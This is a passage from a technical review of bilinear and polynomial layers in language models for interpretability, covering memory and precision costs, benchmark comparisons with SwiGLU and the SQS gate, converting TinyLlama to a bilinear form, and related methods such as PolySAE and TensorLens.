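Factored methods avoid the dense tensor, but their arrays still grow with the number of hidden units, which exceeds the width in a real language model. LLaMA-3-8B, for example, has 14,336 hidden units per layer and a width of 4,096. For a bilinear layer of that shape, the largest array in the factored recursion has one entry for each pair of hidden units and takes up 822 MB. Adding 4,097 units to copy the input and the constant through a residual connection raises this to about 1.4 GB. Each large matrix product needs roughly 10¹² operations. A single modern graphics card can handle this.

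Depth may cause more trouble than width. TinyLlama, a small open language model, has 22 layers, and a stack of 22 bilinear layers takes 2²², or about 4.2 million, copies of its input. If the linear paths dominate, the constant fills all but one of these copies in each main term, so the input has only 0.00002% of the squared weight on the first bond. Even if this share is spread over only ten directions, it could be lost to rounding errors in ordinary seven-digit arithmetic. Using more digits or treating the constant separately should help.

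To guarantee a total error of at most 10% in the composed tensor of the 22-layer stack, the error bound allows each bond to lose only about a billionth of the squared norm. Any useful truncation would probably lose more than that.

### Can such models compete?

Pearce and colleagues found little difference between bilinear layers and SwiGLU in six-layer language models. In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, Abohwo and Mosen (2025) compared five kinds of gated layer, including their own Signed Quadratic Shrink (SQS). They trained four-layer transformers on TinyStories and two-layer image classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

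| Gate | TinyStories loss | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (bilinear) | 1.9065 | 97.80% | 84.61% |
| ReLU | 1.9021 | 97.70% | 84.22% |
| GELU | 1.9061 | 97.89% | 86.81% |
| SwiGLU | 1.9042 | 97.80% | 86.77% |
| SQS | 1.9020 | 97.85% | 86.16% |

The bilinear language model has the highest loss, but the losses span only 0.0045. Abohwo and Mosen report no repeated runs for the language models, so these differences could be chance. The image results are averages over five runs. On Fashion-MNIST, the bilinear network is about two points behind SwiGLU, and the ReLU-gated network does slightly worse still, so the gap isn't specific to polynomial networks.

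These comparisons kept softmax attention, but informal experiments from 2026 also replaced it with bilinear attention, in models of about 500 million parameters trained on web text. With softmax attention, models with bilinear layers and models with SwiGLU needed about the same number of batches to reach a loss of 3.0. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more batches, although bilinear attention also added about 10% more parameters. Models the size of GPT-2 small did much worse with bilinear attention, possibly because their training settings suited softmax.

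The 4% figure is measured in batches, not hours, and softmax attention ran faster because its code is highly optimised. Allowing for these uncertainties, the experimenter estimated that the bilinear variant was between 15% worse and 10% better. These models also normalised the queries and keys separately for each token, so even the bilinear variant was not exactly polynomial.

Dooms and colleagues point out that when data are plentiful, training slightly longer on new data can make up for a small loss of efficiency, but when data are scarce, repeating the same examples may not, since χ-nets sometimes gain nothing from extra epochs. This could matter for specialised tasks with few examples, even if bilinear models do well on web text.

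The evidence also comes only from models far smaller than current language models. Tarasov and colleagues estimate that production models have tens to hundreds of billions of parameters, so the 500-million-parameter runs are at least twenty times smaller. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have a reason to adopt polynomial models at scale if they can't match standard ones, but argue that such models would still be useful for testing interpretability methods.

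### Converting an existing model

Training a bilinear model from scratch would be unnecessary if one could convert an existing model. *Weight-based Decomposition* tried this with TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and whose developers trained it on three trillion tokens. Its gate uses the function

$$\mathrm{Swish}_\beta(x)=x\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta x)$$

with β = 1. At β = 0, the sigmoid is always ½ and the gate becomes x/2, which makes the layer bilinear. The researchers either set β to 0 at once or lowered it gradually while they continued training on 105 million tokens of web text. Both methods reached the same loss, and one graphics card was enough.

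| Model | Tokens of further training | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2.559 |
| Original, fine-tuned | 105 million | 2.294 |
| Bilinear | 105 million | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500 million | 2.354 |

The fine-tuned original is a fairer baseline than the untouched original, which has a higher loss than the bilinear model but learned from a different mix of text. As the bilinear model trains for longer, its loss falls from 0.156 above the fine-tuned baseline to 0.060 above it. A gap of 0.060 means the bilinear model gives the correct next token about 6% less probability, as a geometric average. Its loss was still falling after 500 million tokens, less than 0.02% of the original training data, while the baseline's had levelled off.

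Conversion therefore seems to do little harm, at least as measured by loss. But the researchers warn that it may change the model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably, and they recommend using and studying the bilinear version itself. An explanation of the converted model could be wrong about the original. Conversion also made only the gated layers bilinear. Because softmax attention and normalisation remain between them, the 22 layers together have no single exact tensor, though each layer has its own.

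SQS changes the gate in a different way, and Abohwo and Mosen trained their models with it from scratch. They wanted to avoid the very small gradients that squaring produces for small values and the very large ones it produces for large values. In the version they used, the gate is

$$\sigma(t)=\frac{t-0.01\,\mathrm{sgn}(t)}{1+0.5\,|t|}.$$

For small t, the gate is close to t, so the layer is nearly bilinear. For large t, the gate levels off at 2 or −2. It isn't a polynomial because it contains an absolute value and a division.

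To interpret a layer with this gate, Abohwo and Mosen calculated its eigenvectors as if the gate were missing. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with those of a bilinear network, and none fell below 0.5. However, they no longer describe the layer exactly. At t = 2, for example, a bilinear layer would use a gate value of 2, where SQS uses about 1. Abohwo and Mosen don't report how much this difference changes the scores. In a deep stack, each layer would also pass its error on to the next.

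### A small field

The August 2026 survey by Tarasov and colleagues includes three substantive works on interpretability. In one, Pearce and colleagues analyze bilinear layers, and their circuit for "not" lies within a single layer. Another, PolySAE, adds quadratic and cubic terms to the decoder of a sparse autoencoder, which increases its size by about 3% on GPT-2 small. PolySAE decomposes activations, so its components depend on the data.

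The third, TensorLens, describes an entire ordinary transformer, including attention and normalisation, as one fourth-order tensor. Two of the tensor's modes correspond to positions in the text and two to entries of the activation vector. TensorLens avoids the architectural restrictions of bilinear networks, but its tensor must be recalculated for each input. Each tensor can show how the model processed a particular text but gives no information about a trigger that the text doesn't contain.

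Much of the work on bilinear networks also comes from a few people. Thomas Dooms, for example, co-wrote the papers that introduced eigenvector analysis, χ-nets and tensor similarity. As future work, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues suggest comparing individual paths through deep transformers and including bilinear layers. A brief search found no 2026 paper that decomposes a stack of bilinear layers inside a language model.
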